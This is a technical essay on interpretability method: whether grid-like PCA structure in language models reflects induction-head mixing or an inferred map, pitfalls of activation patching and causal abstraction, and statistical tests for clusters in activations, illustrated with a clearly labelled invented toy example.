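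To test whether averaging over neighbours is enough to produce a grid, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers. PCA of these vectors showed a shapeless cloud. Arditi then added to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors, and after this single step PCA showed a clear 4×4 grid.

The mathematics is simplest for a ring. Let $v_1, \dots, v_8$ be random high-dimensional vectors arranged in a circle, so that $v_8$ is next to $v_1$. They have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so every pair is about the same distance apart. Mixing gives

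$$w_i = v_i + \tfrac12(v_{i-1} + v_{i+1}).$$

Now combine the mixed vectors using a wave that goes round the ring $k$ times. Because $\cos(\theta(i+1)) + \cos(\theta(i-1)) = 2\cos\theta\cos\theta i$,

$$\sum_i \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi ki}{8}\right) w_i = \left(1 + \cos\frac{2\pi k}{8}\right)\sum_i \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi ki}{8}\right) v_i.$$

Mixing therefore multiplies wave $k$ by $1 + \cos(2\pi k/8)$, and its variance by the square of that factor. Sine waves behave the same way. PCA removes the constant wave, $k = 0$, when it subtracts the average.

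| Wave $k$ | Multiplier | Share of variance before mixing | Share after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sine and cosine) | 1.71 | 29% | 73% |
| 2 (sine and cosine) | 1.00 | 29% | 25% |
| 3 (sine and cosine) | 0.29 | 29% | 2% |
| 4 (alternating) | 0 | 14% | 0% |

After mixing, the first two principal components are a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle. Together they explain about 73% of the variance, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. PCA generally tends to produce slow waves like these when similarity changes gradually.

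The mixed vectors are arranged differently from the original ones. If the squared distance between any two original vectors is 2, mixing reduces it to 1 for neighbours and raises it to 2.5 or 3 for other pairs. The Dirichlet energy, which counts only the distances between neighbours, falls by half, so low energy can't distinguish a model that has inferred the graph from one whose attention heads mix adjacent words. Park and colleagues also proved that vectors with the lowest possible energy, given a minimum amount of spread, produce a standard drawing of the graph in their first two principal components. Their proof explains why the picture is so neat, but it doesn't identify what lowered the energy.

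Arditi found signs of mixing in individual vectors too. In the PCA plot, the vector for "math" tended to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane" when it came after "plane", and between the averages for "math" and "egg" when it came after "egg".

### Limits of the mixing explanation

Arditi lists several gaps in this explanation. The simulation adds the previous word's vector unchanged, but a real attention head first passes it through matrices that keep only some of its dimensions and may alter those considerably. The simulation also has only one mixing step, while the model has many heads and layers. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the list, so mixing alone might be expected to produce the grid sooner than it appears. Finally, the analysis covers only one task, which can be done by recalling word pairs.

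The change to the copied vector matters more than it may seem. Suppose the head keeps the length of each copied vector but turns it, so that it has cosine $\rho$ with the original and is otherwise perpendicular to all the words' vectors. With $c = \cos(2\pi k/8)$, mixing then multiplies the variance of wave $k$ by

$$1 + 2\rho c + c^2.$$

The table shows the case $\rho = 1$. At $\rho = 0$, the alternating wave has the largest value, and the first two components no longer form a ring. The ring needs only a little overlap between the copied vector and the original. The slowest waves have the largest values once $\rho$ passes about 0.15, and at $\rho = 0.5$ they account for 49% of the variance. Measuring this overlap in Llama's previous-token heads would directly test Arditi's explanation.

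Another result supports mixing. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, repeated the grid experiment and compared the PCA planes from different runs. The planes were very similar when the same words were in the same places, but barely aligned when those words were rearranged, which Ransome had not expected. Mixing predicts this because, in the ring, the plane's directions are weighted sums of the words' own vectors, and the weights depend on where each word sits. If the model represented every map in one dedicated part of its activation space, rearranging the words should not have moved the plane.

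### Editing the grid

In an appendix, Park and colleagues had tried changing the grid while leaving the attention heads alone, which neither ablating heads nor the simulation does. They replaced the first two principal components of the current word's vector with those of another word, as if moving it to another place on the grid. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new place.

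| Edit | Ring | 4×4 grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| Two principal components | 61% | 57% |
| Three principal components | 77% | 68% |

They described this cautiously, concluding that the components have "some" causal role but don't provide a full explanation.

Ransome removed a three-dimensional subspace that contained most of the grid's plane in ten separate runs. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%. Switching off the top 32 of what Ransome calls copy heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the subspace as well reduced it to 20%. Ransome concluded that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute to the task, rather than a by-product.

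Both experiments establish that the model uses information in these directions, but not that it uses the grid, because the directions also carry information about which word is which. In the ring of eight, the original vector $v_3$ contains no information about its neighbours, but its projection onto the plane that PCA finds after mixing still lands at the third place on the circle. Moving a vector to another place in this plane therefore also makes it more like the word that belongs there. An induction circuit would then recall that word's successors, which are the neighbours that Park and colleagues counted as a success.

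The random controls can't show whether accuracy falls because the grid is gone or because information about word identity is gone. The 16 average vectors vary in only 15 dimensions, so in the simple mixing model three of these dimensions hold about a fifth of the information that separates the original words. A random three-dimensional subspace of Llama's 4,096 dimensions holds less than a thousandth of it. A fairer control would remove three other directions from the same 15 that carry as much information about word identity but not the slow waves that form the grid. If accuracy fell by the same amount, there would be no reason to attribute the drop to the loss of the grid.

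### Models that encode a grid but fail to use it

If the grid works as a map, the model should be able to use it for something other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using four chat models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. They call a representation "deployable" in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and "inert" if it doesn't.

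The first test changed where the walk appeared. When it came at the start of the models' own replies, the models reliably continued it with a valid word. When the user's message contained the walk and an instruction to predict the next word, a few formatting tokens separated the last word from the prediction, and the models struggled. The grid was about equally clear in both cases.

In a second task, the model saw the walk, then examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was generally poor, reaching only about 40% on the 4×4 grid. For one-step rules on a grid, guessing any word that had appeared next to the input would score about 30%. When Lepori and colleagues gave the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%, so those models could learn the rule. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, reasoning models from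 2025, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

These failures are evidence that a grid in the plot doesn't give the model a general-purpose map. The grid may still be useful in Park and colleagues' original task, since the definitions allow a representation to be inert in one context and deployable in another.

Induction circuits also explain much of the pattern. An induction head can recall what followed "apple" when "apple" is the current token, but in the user-message version the current token is a formatting token. In the second task, Lepori and colleagues found that the same words' vectors reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk. Mixing would also produce this, because a word in an example no longer follows one of its neighbours. The models may have failed partly because they needed the grid in the examples, where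 the vectors reflected it less faithfully.

### Evidence for two mechanisms

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama-3.1-8B both recalls word pairs and infers the overall graph. They gave the model lists of words that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring. When the two graphs used the same 16 words and each supplied half the list, PCA plots showed traces of both graphs. They consider this hard to explain by copying alone, because they expect copying to produce a single blend.

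This part of the evidence is weak. Neighbour mixing on such a list should strengthen the slow waves of both graphs, and PCA can then assign them to different components. PCA components are perpendicular by construction, so finding the graphs in perpendicular planes doesn't show that the model stores them separately. The energy measure should fall as neighbours move closer together, but it rose from 0.785 for short lists to 0.828 for long ones.

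Their interventions are a more direct test of whether the model uses the structure. They prepared 200 pairs of lists, each with one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended with the same word. They copied the model's vector at the last word from one list to the other and measured how far the predictions shifted towards the first list's graph, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete shift. The shift was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

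The model has only 32 layers, so by layer 30 the vector largely determines the next word. Replacing the vector should shift the prediction almost completely, whatever mechanism produced the vector. Kowalyshyn and colleagues therefore looked separately at neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the list receiving the vector. In the late layers, the transferred vector raised the scores of these neighbours too, and the researchers take this as evidence against simple copying. But the vector came from a list that contained those pairs. In a grid walk of 1,400 words, each of the 48 possible steps occurs about 29 times, so an induction circuit could easily have recalled the pairs before the transfer.

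The steering experiment avoids part of this problem. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average vector for ring lists from the average for grid lists, using 1,000 of each, and added the difference to the model's vectors while it processed new ring lists. At the highest strength, the predictions moved 0.449 of the way towards the grid. The same measure was 0.019 for a random vector of the same length and −0.006 for a vector computed from lists with shuffled labels. Subtracting the difference, rather than adding it, strengthened the preference for the ring.

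These are good controls, and they make it likely that the direction carries information about the type of graph, but the size of the effect is ambiguous. If the model prefers the ring after a ring list as strongly as it prefers the grid after a grid list, removing the preference for the ring would be enough to score 0.5. A score of 0.449 could mean that steering weakened the ring's neighbours without adding much information about the grid's. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that neighbours missing from the list were much harder to promote by steering, which fits this reading.

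### Where the dispute stands

Arditi's explanation of how the model predicts the next word is the best supported. Induction circuits are sufficient in principle, and switching off their heads harms performance far more than switching off random heads. Mixing also explains why a grid appears, although nobody has yet measured whether Llama's heads preserve enough of the copied vectors for it to work. This evidence doesn't show that the grid is a by-product, because removing the grid's directions harms performance.

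Lepori and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the models have a map they can use freely. Kowalyshyn and colleagues may be right that a second mechanism tracks the type of graph, but their results so far can be explained without one.

Omitting one step from the walk could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the walk covers the grid thoroughly but never moves between the neighbouring words "sand" and "sun". An induction circuit would have no earlier pair of these words to copy. A model that had inferred a regular grid might still predict "sun" after "sand", and editing the grid directions should then change that prediction in particular.

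A model trained on walks can apparently do more than recall pairs. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on a million walks, with each move recorded as a word like NORTH or EAST and the places renamed for every walk. The model could complete a loop, which requires working out from the moves that the next place is the starting point.

To find where the model did this, Baumgartner and colleagues set the vectors of all past direction words to zero at the input to one layer at a time. On loops of four to twelve steps, accuracy was near zero when they zeroed the vectors in the early layers, but 100% from layer 8 onwards. By then the model had evidently moved the information it needed into other vectors. A linear probe could also read the coordinates of each place at layer 8 ($R^2$ of about 0.93). This is better evidence of a working map,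 because the task requires information that no single earlier pair supplies. However, models trained to find shortest paths depended on the direction words in every layer, so working with grids doesn't always lead to a map.

### Patching that opens a dormant pathway

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect and still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons:

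$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only the third neuron affects the output. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 5, then on 1, and patches only the direction halfway between the first two neurons, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden vectors are $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. Along this direction they differ by $4/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the second vector and gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is

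$$0\cdot3 + 2\cdot2 + 1\cdot1 = 5.$$

The network now behaves as if its input were 5 because the patch used the variation in the disconnected neuron to switch on the dormant one. The researcher may wrongly conclude that this direction stores the input. Patching both neurons completely would give $(5, 0, 1)$ and leave the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the directions' roles in this tiny network depend partly on how it is described, because rotating the hidden space can make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. In a transformer, the architecture makes the distinction less arbitrary. A feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity can't affect anything later. This leaves many disconnected directions that a fitted patch can use.

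Makelov and colleagues found the problem in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then say that John gave something away, and stop just before the recipient's name. The model should complete this example with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model tracks which name came first, and the feed-forward neurons in layer 8 seemed to play little part. Makelov and colleagues were still able to use an optimisation method to find a direction among those neurons that appeared to carry the order of the names. They found another direction in the residual stream, through which all the information at that position must pass.

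The table gives the percentage by which patching reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A value above 100% means the wrong name led on average.

| What they patched | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The complete vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction carries the information. Every direction there is connected to some component, so the researchers removed the part that doesn't affect three important attention heads. Among the feed-forward neurons, most of the effect depended on activity that can't reach the output by itself, and patching all the neurons had the opposite effect. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random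 numbers.

Makelov and colleagues can't rule out that the layer contains two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out. But they expect to find such directions in every feed-forward layer between two parts of a model that communicate, and they consider it implausible that all those layers contain cancelling signals.

This particular problem is less likely to affect the grid edits, because Park and colleagues and Ransome worked in the residual stream. It also affects attempts to locate facts. Makelov and colleagues used an edit along one direction to approximate a popular method of rewriting a fact in a model's weights. Removing the disconnected part eliminated almost all of the edit's effect. This could explain why earlier researchers could rewrite facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

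### Alignments that fit any network

Some researchers use causal abstraction to test a complete algorithm rather than a single direction. They match parts of the network's hidden vectors to the variables of a proposed algorithm. They then run the network on one input, replace the part that stands for one variable with the same part from another input, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of outputs that match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

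A variable may not have its own neurons, so researchers first transform the hidden vector with a reversible function, called an alignment map, that gives each variable its own coordinates. The map is usually a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

Suppose a network correctly reports whether two bits, $a$ and $b$, are equal, and a researcher proposes that it first stores $a$ and then compares it with $b$. If the four possible inputs have four different hidden vectors $h(a, b)$, there is a reversible map that sends each vector to the coordinates $(a, b)$. To test the proposal, the researcher replaces the first coordinate with $a'$ from another input, then reverses the map to get $h(a', b)$. The network normally produces this vector for the input $(a', b)$, so it answers correctly.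 Because the map acts as a lookup table, the proposed algorithm passes the test perfectly no matter how the network compares the bits.

Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm for a task fits any network in this way under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always have different hidden vectors.
- Every output is reachable from every layer.
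- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. To test this, the researchers trained flexible maps for Pythia language models on a name task like the one above. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. On new examples, the maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even for models with random weights, which can't do the task.

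Rotations were more informative. For the model with 410 million parameters, they came close to perfect accuracy only after training, and they improved roughly as the model got better at the task. Restricting the map to rotations therefore let the test fail in some cases. But the restricted test would miss a variable if the network stored it in a way that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Using a rotation doesn't prevent the dormant-pathway problem either, since Makelov and colleagues' misleading patch used a single straight direction.

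### Controls for a sound intervention

To test whether a network uses a structure, a researcher should predict what the network will output when the structure is set to a chosen false value, then set that value and check. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku false character counts. Lower accuracy after deleting the structure is weaker evidence, because many kinds of damage can lower accuracy.

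The other controls deal with different ways of getting the predicted result for the wrong reason:

- **Matched edits.** Compare the edit with others of the same size that affect as much relevant information. For the word grid, this means other directions that distinguish the words. A direction fitted to shuffled labels measures how much of the effect comes from the fitting procedure.
- **Larger and smaller patches.** Patch the complete component, then patch the direction without the part that can't reach the output. If the effect disappears in either case, suspect a dormant pathway.
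- **Normal values.** Check that the edited vectors, and the later activity they cause, resemble those from ordinary inputs. In the three-neuron example, the second neuron jumped from its constant value of zero to 2.
- **New examples.** Fit directions and maps on some inputs and test them on others with different words and sentence patterns. Makelov and colleagues found that their optimisation method could overfit when the training sentences used only a few names.
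- **Random networks.** Fix the flexibility of the map in advance and repeat the whole procedure on untrained networks. If it works equally well there, it doesn't identify a learned algorithm.
- **Rival mechanisms.** Include cases in which the rival explanation predicts a different output, such as the missing step between "sand" and "sun".

An edit that has no effect doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the structure, because a second mechanism may take over when the researcher disables the first. Researchers can detect this by comparing the effect of editing both mechanisms together with the effect of editing each one alone.

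## A worked test of a cluster-anchor claim

Suppose the toy model with six groups takes a row of 60 noisy sensor readings and must locate a signal at one of 60 positions along the row, numbered 0 to 59. It has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and an output layer with one logit per position. A researcher runs t-SNE on 3,000 vectors from the first hidden layer, 50 for each position, and gets six tight groups. Each group contains the vectors for ten neighbouring positions (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on). The network and all the results given for it are invented.

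### The claim as a set of predictions

The researcher suspects that the network has found something like decimal notation, with an anchor for the tens and an offset from that anchor for the units. The hidden vector for position 23 would then be roughly

$$h \approx c_2 + o_3,$$

where $c_2$ is the anchor for the twenties and $o_3$ is an offset shared by all positions ending in 3. This version of the claim makes predictions that could fail:

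1. The first hidden layer has six anchors, with breaks between positions 9 and 10, 19 and 20, and so on.
2. If the researcher exchanges $c_2$ for $c_5$ in a vector for position 23, the network answers 53.
3. A network of the same size that can't form groups makes more errors.
4. Networks trained from other seeds form the same groups.

The researcher writes these down before testing anything else, and uses new inputs for every test, because the original 3,000 suggested the claim.

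### Why an ordinary test fails

A t-test divides the difference between two averages by the error that chance would produce. It assumes that somebody chose the two groups without looking at the values, but a clustering algorithm uses the values to pick groups that make the difference large.

Take 200 numbers from a standard normal distribution, which has a single peak and no clusters, and split them at the mean. The upper half averages $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and the lower half −0.80, so the halves are 1.60 apart. The variance within each half is $1 - 2/\pi \approx 0.36$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.60. With 100 points a side,

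$$t = \frac{1.60}{0.60\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}}} \approx 19.$$

A $t$ of 2 usually counts as significant. More data makes the problem worse, since 1,000 points on each side give a $t$ of about 59.

In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated how often an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the difference between two clusters contains the true value. The interval contained it 91% of the time when the clusters were very distinct and 86% of the time when the signal was moderate, but only 37% of the time when there were no clusters, which is when a researcher most needs a warning.

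Holding back some of the data doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the researcher finds the split at zero in one sample and applies it to 200 new numbers from the same distribution. The new numbers above zero still average 0.80 and those below it −0.80, so $t$ is again about 19. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) reports the same failure after clustering one part of a dataset and assigning the remaining points to those clusters. The test fails in both cases because the new points' own values still decide which group they join.

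### Held-out data and data thinning

Held-out data does work if something other than the vector determines its group, such as the signal's position in the toy model. The researcher runs the network on new inputs and puts every vector for positions 20 to 29 in one group, wherever it lies.

If there is no such outside label, the researcher can split each measurement in two instead of splitting the set of measurements. Neufeld and colleagues describe this method, called data thinning. In its simplest form, $x$ is a measurement with Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$, and $e$ is artificial noise with the same variance. Then

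$$\text{Cov}(x+e,\ x-e) = \sigma^2 - \sigma^2 = 0,$$

and because the noise is Gaussian, $x+e$ and $x-e$ are independent. The researcher finds clusters in the $x+e$ values and tests them on the $x-e$ values. For the single normal distribution, the two halves now have the same average in the test data, apart from chance.

*Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* (2026) points out a drawback of thinning: it tests clusters found in a noisy copy of the data, not the ones the researcher first found. In one of the paper's simulations, thinning detected a moderate difference 73% of the time, while a test of the original clusters detected it 45% of the time. The paper warns that the two rates are not directly comparable because the clusters differ.

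### Comparisons with unclustered data

The single-Gaussian null model is a good start, but data without clusters can easily beat it when the inputs have an order. For example, points spread evenly along a straight line and cut into six equal pieces have a silhouette score of about 0.55. The toy model's positions lie in a row, so the researcher also needs a null model made of smooth paths, like the one for arcs in PCA plots.

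The gap statistic uses unclustered data to choose the number of clusters. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, introduced it to deal with the fact that adding clusters almost always reduces the spread within them. Let $W_k$ be the total squared distance of the points from their cluster centres when there are $k$ clusters. The gap is

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{average of } \log W_k \text{ in reference data} - \log W_k,$$

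where the reference data often fill a box evenly. The usual rule picks the smallest $k$ whose gap is at least as large as the next one, after allowing for simulation error.

Splitting a normal distribution in half leaves 36% of the squared distance, compared with 25% for evenly spread data. Going from one cluster to two therefore changes the gap by $\log 0.25 - \log 0.36 \approx -0.37$, and the rule correctly stays at one cluster. For two normal distributions centred at −3 and 3, the split leaves about 10%, so the gap rises by 0.92 and the rule chooses more than one cluster. The gap statistic can still be wrong for a curved path, because an evenly filled box is a poor match for a curve even when the curve has no breaks.

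### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues keep the original clusters and correct the test. They calculate the p-value by comparing the observed difference only with differences from datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters.

To calculate it, they slide the two clusters towards each other or further apart, leaving everything else unchanged, and record the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. Call this set of distances $S$. If $d$ is the observed distance between the cluster averages, and $\phi$ is the distance that chance would produce between two groups with the same true average, then

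$$p = P(\phi \ge d \mid \phi \in S).$$

In one of their illustrations, $d$ is 4 and $S$ contains every distance from 2.8 upwards.

The split normal distribution shows why this works. Suppose the algorithm is k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, and the points nearest the split lie 0.006 from it on either side. If the halves move more than 0.012 closer together, some points cross the split and the clusters change. $S$ therefore starts at about 1.584, just below the observed 1.596. With a known standard deviation of 1, the p-value is about 0.38, so the test no longer gives evidence for two clusters.

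Gao and colleagues tried both tests on measurements of penguins and on gene activity in blood cells.

| Clusters compared | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of the same penguin species | 0.004 | 0.59 |
| Two clusters of different penguin species | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| Another two clusters of different species | below $10^{-10}$ | 0.000002 |
| Three clusters from one type of T cell | below $10^{-307}$ | 0.20 to 0.70 |
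| Three clusters matching three cell types | below $10^{-307}$ | below $10^{-27}$ |

The corrected test avoids the false discoveries but misses some real differences, as the second row shows. It has little power when the observed distance is close to the edge of $S$. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the method to k-means. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the clustering itself and gives a valid p-value each time two clusters merge.

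These methods are harder to justify for activation vectors. Gao and colleagues' test assumes Gaussian noise with a known covariance, but a ReLU layer outputs many exact zeros. They estimated the noise from data they had not clustered and showed that, for large samples, overestimating it is safe. Estimating it from the spread within clusters is risky because this underestimates the noise. In the split normal distribution, it gives a standard deviation of 0.60 instead of 1.

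A significant result also wouldn't prove separate clusters exist, because the test only compares averages. Vectors spread evenly along a line have different averages at its two ends. For the toy model, where new inputs are easy to generate, it is simpler to group the vectors by position and measure the breaks directly.

### Do the six groups exist, and did training produce them?

On new inputs, the six groups have a silhouette score of 0.71 in all 64 dimensions. None of the researcher's 99 simulated Gaussian datasets scores above 0.09, and none of the 99 simulated smooth paths scores above 0.52. The average vectors for neighbouring positions are about 0.3 apart within a block of ten but about 6.6 apart across a break. If the smooth paths had scored as high as the network, or if the step from 29 to 30 had been no longer than the step from 24 to 25, the researcher would have stopped here and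 concluded that the t-SNE plot had cut a continuous path into pieces.

The researcher then checks simpler explanations. The network has 60 output labels, so neural collapse would produce 60 clusters just before the output, but the researcher found six in an earlier layer. The objective has no term that favours groups. When the researcher rotates the directions along which the activation function acts and retrains the network, the groups still contain the same positions and don't line up with the new directions. If the groups had moved with those directions, the researcher would have had to attribute them to the activation function.

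The sensor readings have no breaks at the tens, and every position is equally common in the training data. A break in the readings would have explained the groups without any learning. Finally, the researcher repeats the analysis on 99 untrained copies of the network. Their highest silhouette is 0.49, compared with 0.71 for the trained network, so $p = 0.01$. If many untrained copies had scored above 0.71, there would be no reason to say training produced the groups.

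### Exchanging one anchor for another

The main causal test replaces one anchor and keeps the offset. For a vector $h$ in group $i$, the researcher computes

$$h' = h - c_i + c_j$$

and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The anchors $c_i$ and $c_j$ are group averages from inputs that the researcher doesn't use in the test. A vector for 23 moved from the twenties to the fifties should give 53, and a vector for 48 moved to the tens should give 18.

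Every pair of anchors is 6.0 apart, so each control displacement also has length 6.0. Some go in completely random directions. Others go in random directions within the five-dimensional space that contains the differences between anchors, which makes them a fairer control.

| Edit on 1,000 new inputs (invented results) | Predicted position | Right block, wrong last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of anchors | 88% | 7% |
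| Random displacement | 1% | 3% |
| Random displacement between the anchors | 4% | 11% |

The exchange works far more often than either control. The edited vectors are also about as close to real vectors for the new position as those real vectors are to each other, so the edit hasn't pushed the network into an unusual state.

If the controls had produced the predicted answer as often as the exchange did, the researcher would have had to drop the word "anchor", because the groups would be real but there would be no evidence that the later layers use them as the claim says. If the exchanged vectors had instead usually produced an answer in the fifties with the wrong last digit, the network would be using the groups without sharing offsets between them.

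### An anchor or only an average?

Every set of vectors has an average, including sets with no cluster, and exchanging averages can work for reasons unrelated to anchors. Suppose the rest of the network were linear, with output $Vh + b$. Then

$$V(h - c_2 + c_5) + b = (Vh + b) + V(c_5 - c_2).$$

For any two groups, the edit adds the difference between their average outputs. The toy model has another ReLU layer, but the edit can still work without anchors if the vectors follow a smooth path. For example, if the vectors for positions 0 to 59 lay evenly along a straight line, subtracting the average for the twenties and adding the average for the fifties would move the vector for 23 exactly 30 positions along, and the network would output 53.

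The researcher can test for this by drawing the blocks in the wrong places. Take the blocks 15 to 24 and 45 to 54, which are also 30 positions apart, and exchange their averages in a vector for 23. On a straight line the result is again 53. But if the anchors are real, the average for 15 to 24 lies halfway between $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the average for 45 to 54 lies halfway between $c_4$ and $c_5$. The edit gives

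$$h' = h + \tfrac12(c_4 + c_5 - c_1 - c_2) = o_3 + \tfrac12(c_2 + c_4 + c_5 - c_1).$$

Ignoring the offset, this point is about 4.2 from each of $c_2$, $c_4$ and $c_5$, while real vectors lie about 1.3 from their own anchor, so the network should fail. In the invented results, it gives 53, or the equivalent for other inputs, only 6% of the time. If the misplaced blocks had worked as well as the real ones, the test would have supported only the weaker conclusion that position affects the vectors smoothly and the six centres are ordinary averages.

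This test doesn't work if the anchors are evenly spaced along a line, because the two edits would be identical. In that case, the researcher can move a vector gradually from one anchor to the other. The answer should count up through 24, 25 and 26 if the path is smooth, but stay at 23 for a while and then jump to 53 if there are anchors.

### Does clustering save anything?

The obvious alternative to clustering is an evenly spaced path. The researcher trains networks with a penalty on uneven steps,

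$$\lambda\sum_{p=0}^{58}(d_p - \bar d)^2,$$

where $d_p$ is the distance between the average vectors for positions $p$ and $p+1$, and $\bar d$ is the average of those distances. An evenly spaced path has no penalty. The clustered network would have a large one, because five of its 59 steps are about 20 times as long as the rest. The researcher checks that the breaks have gone, then compares the errors on new inputs.

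| Neurons per hidden layer | Parameters | Error, free to cluster (invented) | Error, kept from clustering (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,268 | 9.4% | 15.8% |
| 32 | 4,988 | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| 64 | 11,964 | 2.1% | 3.0% |

Each number is an average over 20 seeds. The penalised network needs 80 neurons per layer, or 16,220 parameters, to reach an error of 2.1%, so clustering saves about a quarter of the parameters at that accuracy.

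The penalty might raise the error for some other reason, such as making training harder. To check, the researcher applies it to a similar task on which unrestricted networks don't cluster, and the error hardly changes. If it had risen as much as in the original task, the comparison would not be evidence about clusters. If the errors in the table had been equal, the researcher could still say that the network uses anchors, but not that they are efficient.

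### Other seeds, widths and data

A second training run can produce equally good clusters with different members. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, trained image classifiers on broad categories, each made up of several narrower ones that the networks had no labels for. They clustered the internal vectors within each broad category. Different training runs recovered the narrower categories about equally well but mostly grouped different images. Agreement between runs was higher in the late layers when the broad categories combined unrelated kinds of object.

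The researcher should therefore compare the groups' members as well as the scores. Nguyen and Kornblith used the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when two groupings agree only by chance and 1 when they are identical. They found that vision transformers formed less distinct clusters than ResNets with similar performance, so a result from one architecture may not apply to another.

In the toy model, 18 of 20 seeds give six groups, with an average index of 0.93 between them, so the grouping is not specific to the original network. Networks with 32 neurons per layer also form six groups, but those with 16 form only four, of 15 positions each. On a row of 90 positions, new networks with 64 neurons per layer form nine groups of ten. The exchange test works in all these versions. Six groups are therefore specific to the original row of 60 positions, while groups of ten appear whenever the layers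 are wide enough.

### Clusters in an image denoiser

In 2025, researchers reported "emergent clusters" in a denoiser, a network trained only to remove noise from images. Image generators use such networks to turn random noise into a picture step by step. The researchers trained this one, which had about 13 million parameters, on about 1.2 million small, unlabelled photographs. For each photograph, they averaged each of the 512 channels in the network's middle block over the whole image, then ran k-means on the resulting vectors.

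The photographs clustered by their overall look more than by the objects in them. Dogs were grouped by pose instead of breed, and one cluster contained various sea creatures against blue backgrounds. In all 100 randomly chosen pairs of clusters, the centres were more than two standard deviations apart, measured along the line between them. Classes labelled by people overlapped much more.

These measurements use all 512 dimensions, so they don't depend on the t-SNE plot. But they come from the same vectors that defined the clusters, and splitting unclustered data can produce similar separations. If a normal distribution is cut in half, the means of the halves are 1.60/0.60 ≈ 2.6 within-half standard deviations apart. For neighbouring equal pieces of an evenly filled line, the figure is about 3.5. The comparison with labelled classes is also uneven, because k-means chooses compact groups and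 people don't label classes for compactness. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the vectors form separate clusters. The researchers could test this by running k-means on unclustered data with the same covariance and comparing the separations.

The denoiser does better on some of the other checks. Its training used no labels, and no penalty that encouraged it to form groups. Photographs that were nearest to each other by these 512 numbers had similar content, while those nearest by raw pixels did not, so the network's vectors contain more than pixel similarity. However, the researchers didn't compare it with an untrained network, which might also group photographs by texture or colour.

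They also showed that the network uses the vectors. Starting from noise, they repeatedly adjusted an image until its 512 numbers matched those of a chosen photograph, and let the denoiser continue. The results shared the photograph's layout and many of its details. This is good causal evidence for the vectors as a whole, but it doesn't test the clusters. The further apart two vectors were, the more the images generated from them tended to differ, which fits a smooth map at least as well as a set of anchors.

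The researchers could use the same method to test the claim by swapping cluster centres. They could take the vector for a dog on grass, subtract the centre of its cluster, add the centre of the sea-creature cluster and generate images. If the centres are anchors, the images should take on the overall look of the new cluster but keep whatever the offset encodes, such as the position of the main object. Moving the vector the same distance in other directions should not have this effect.

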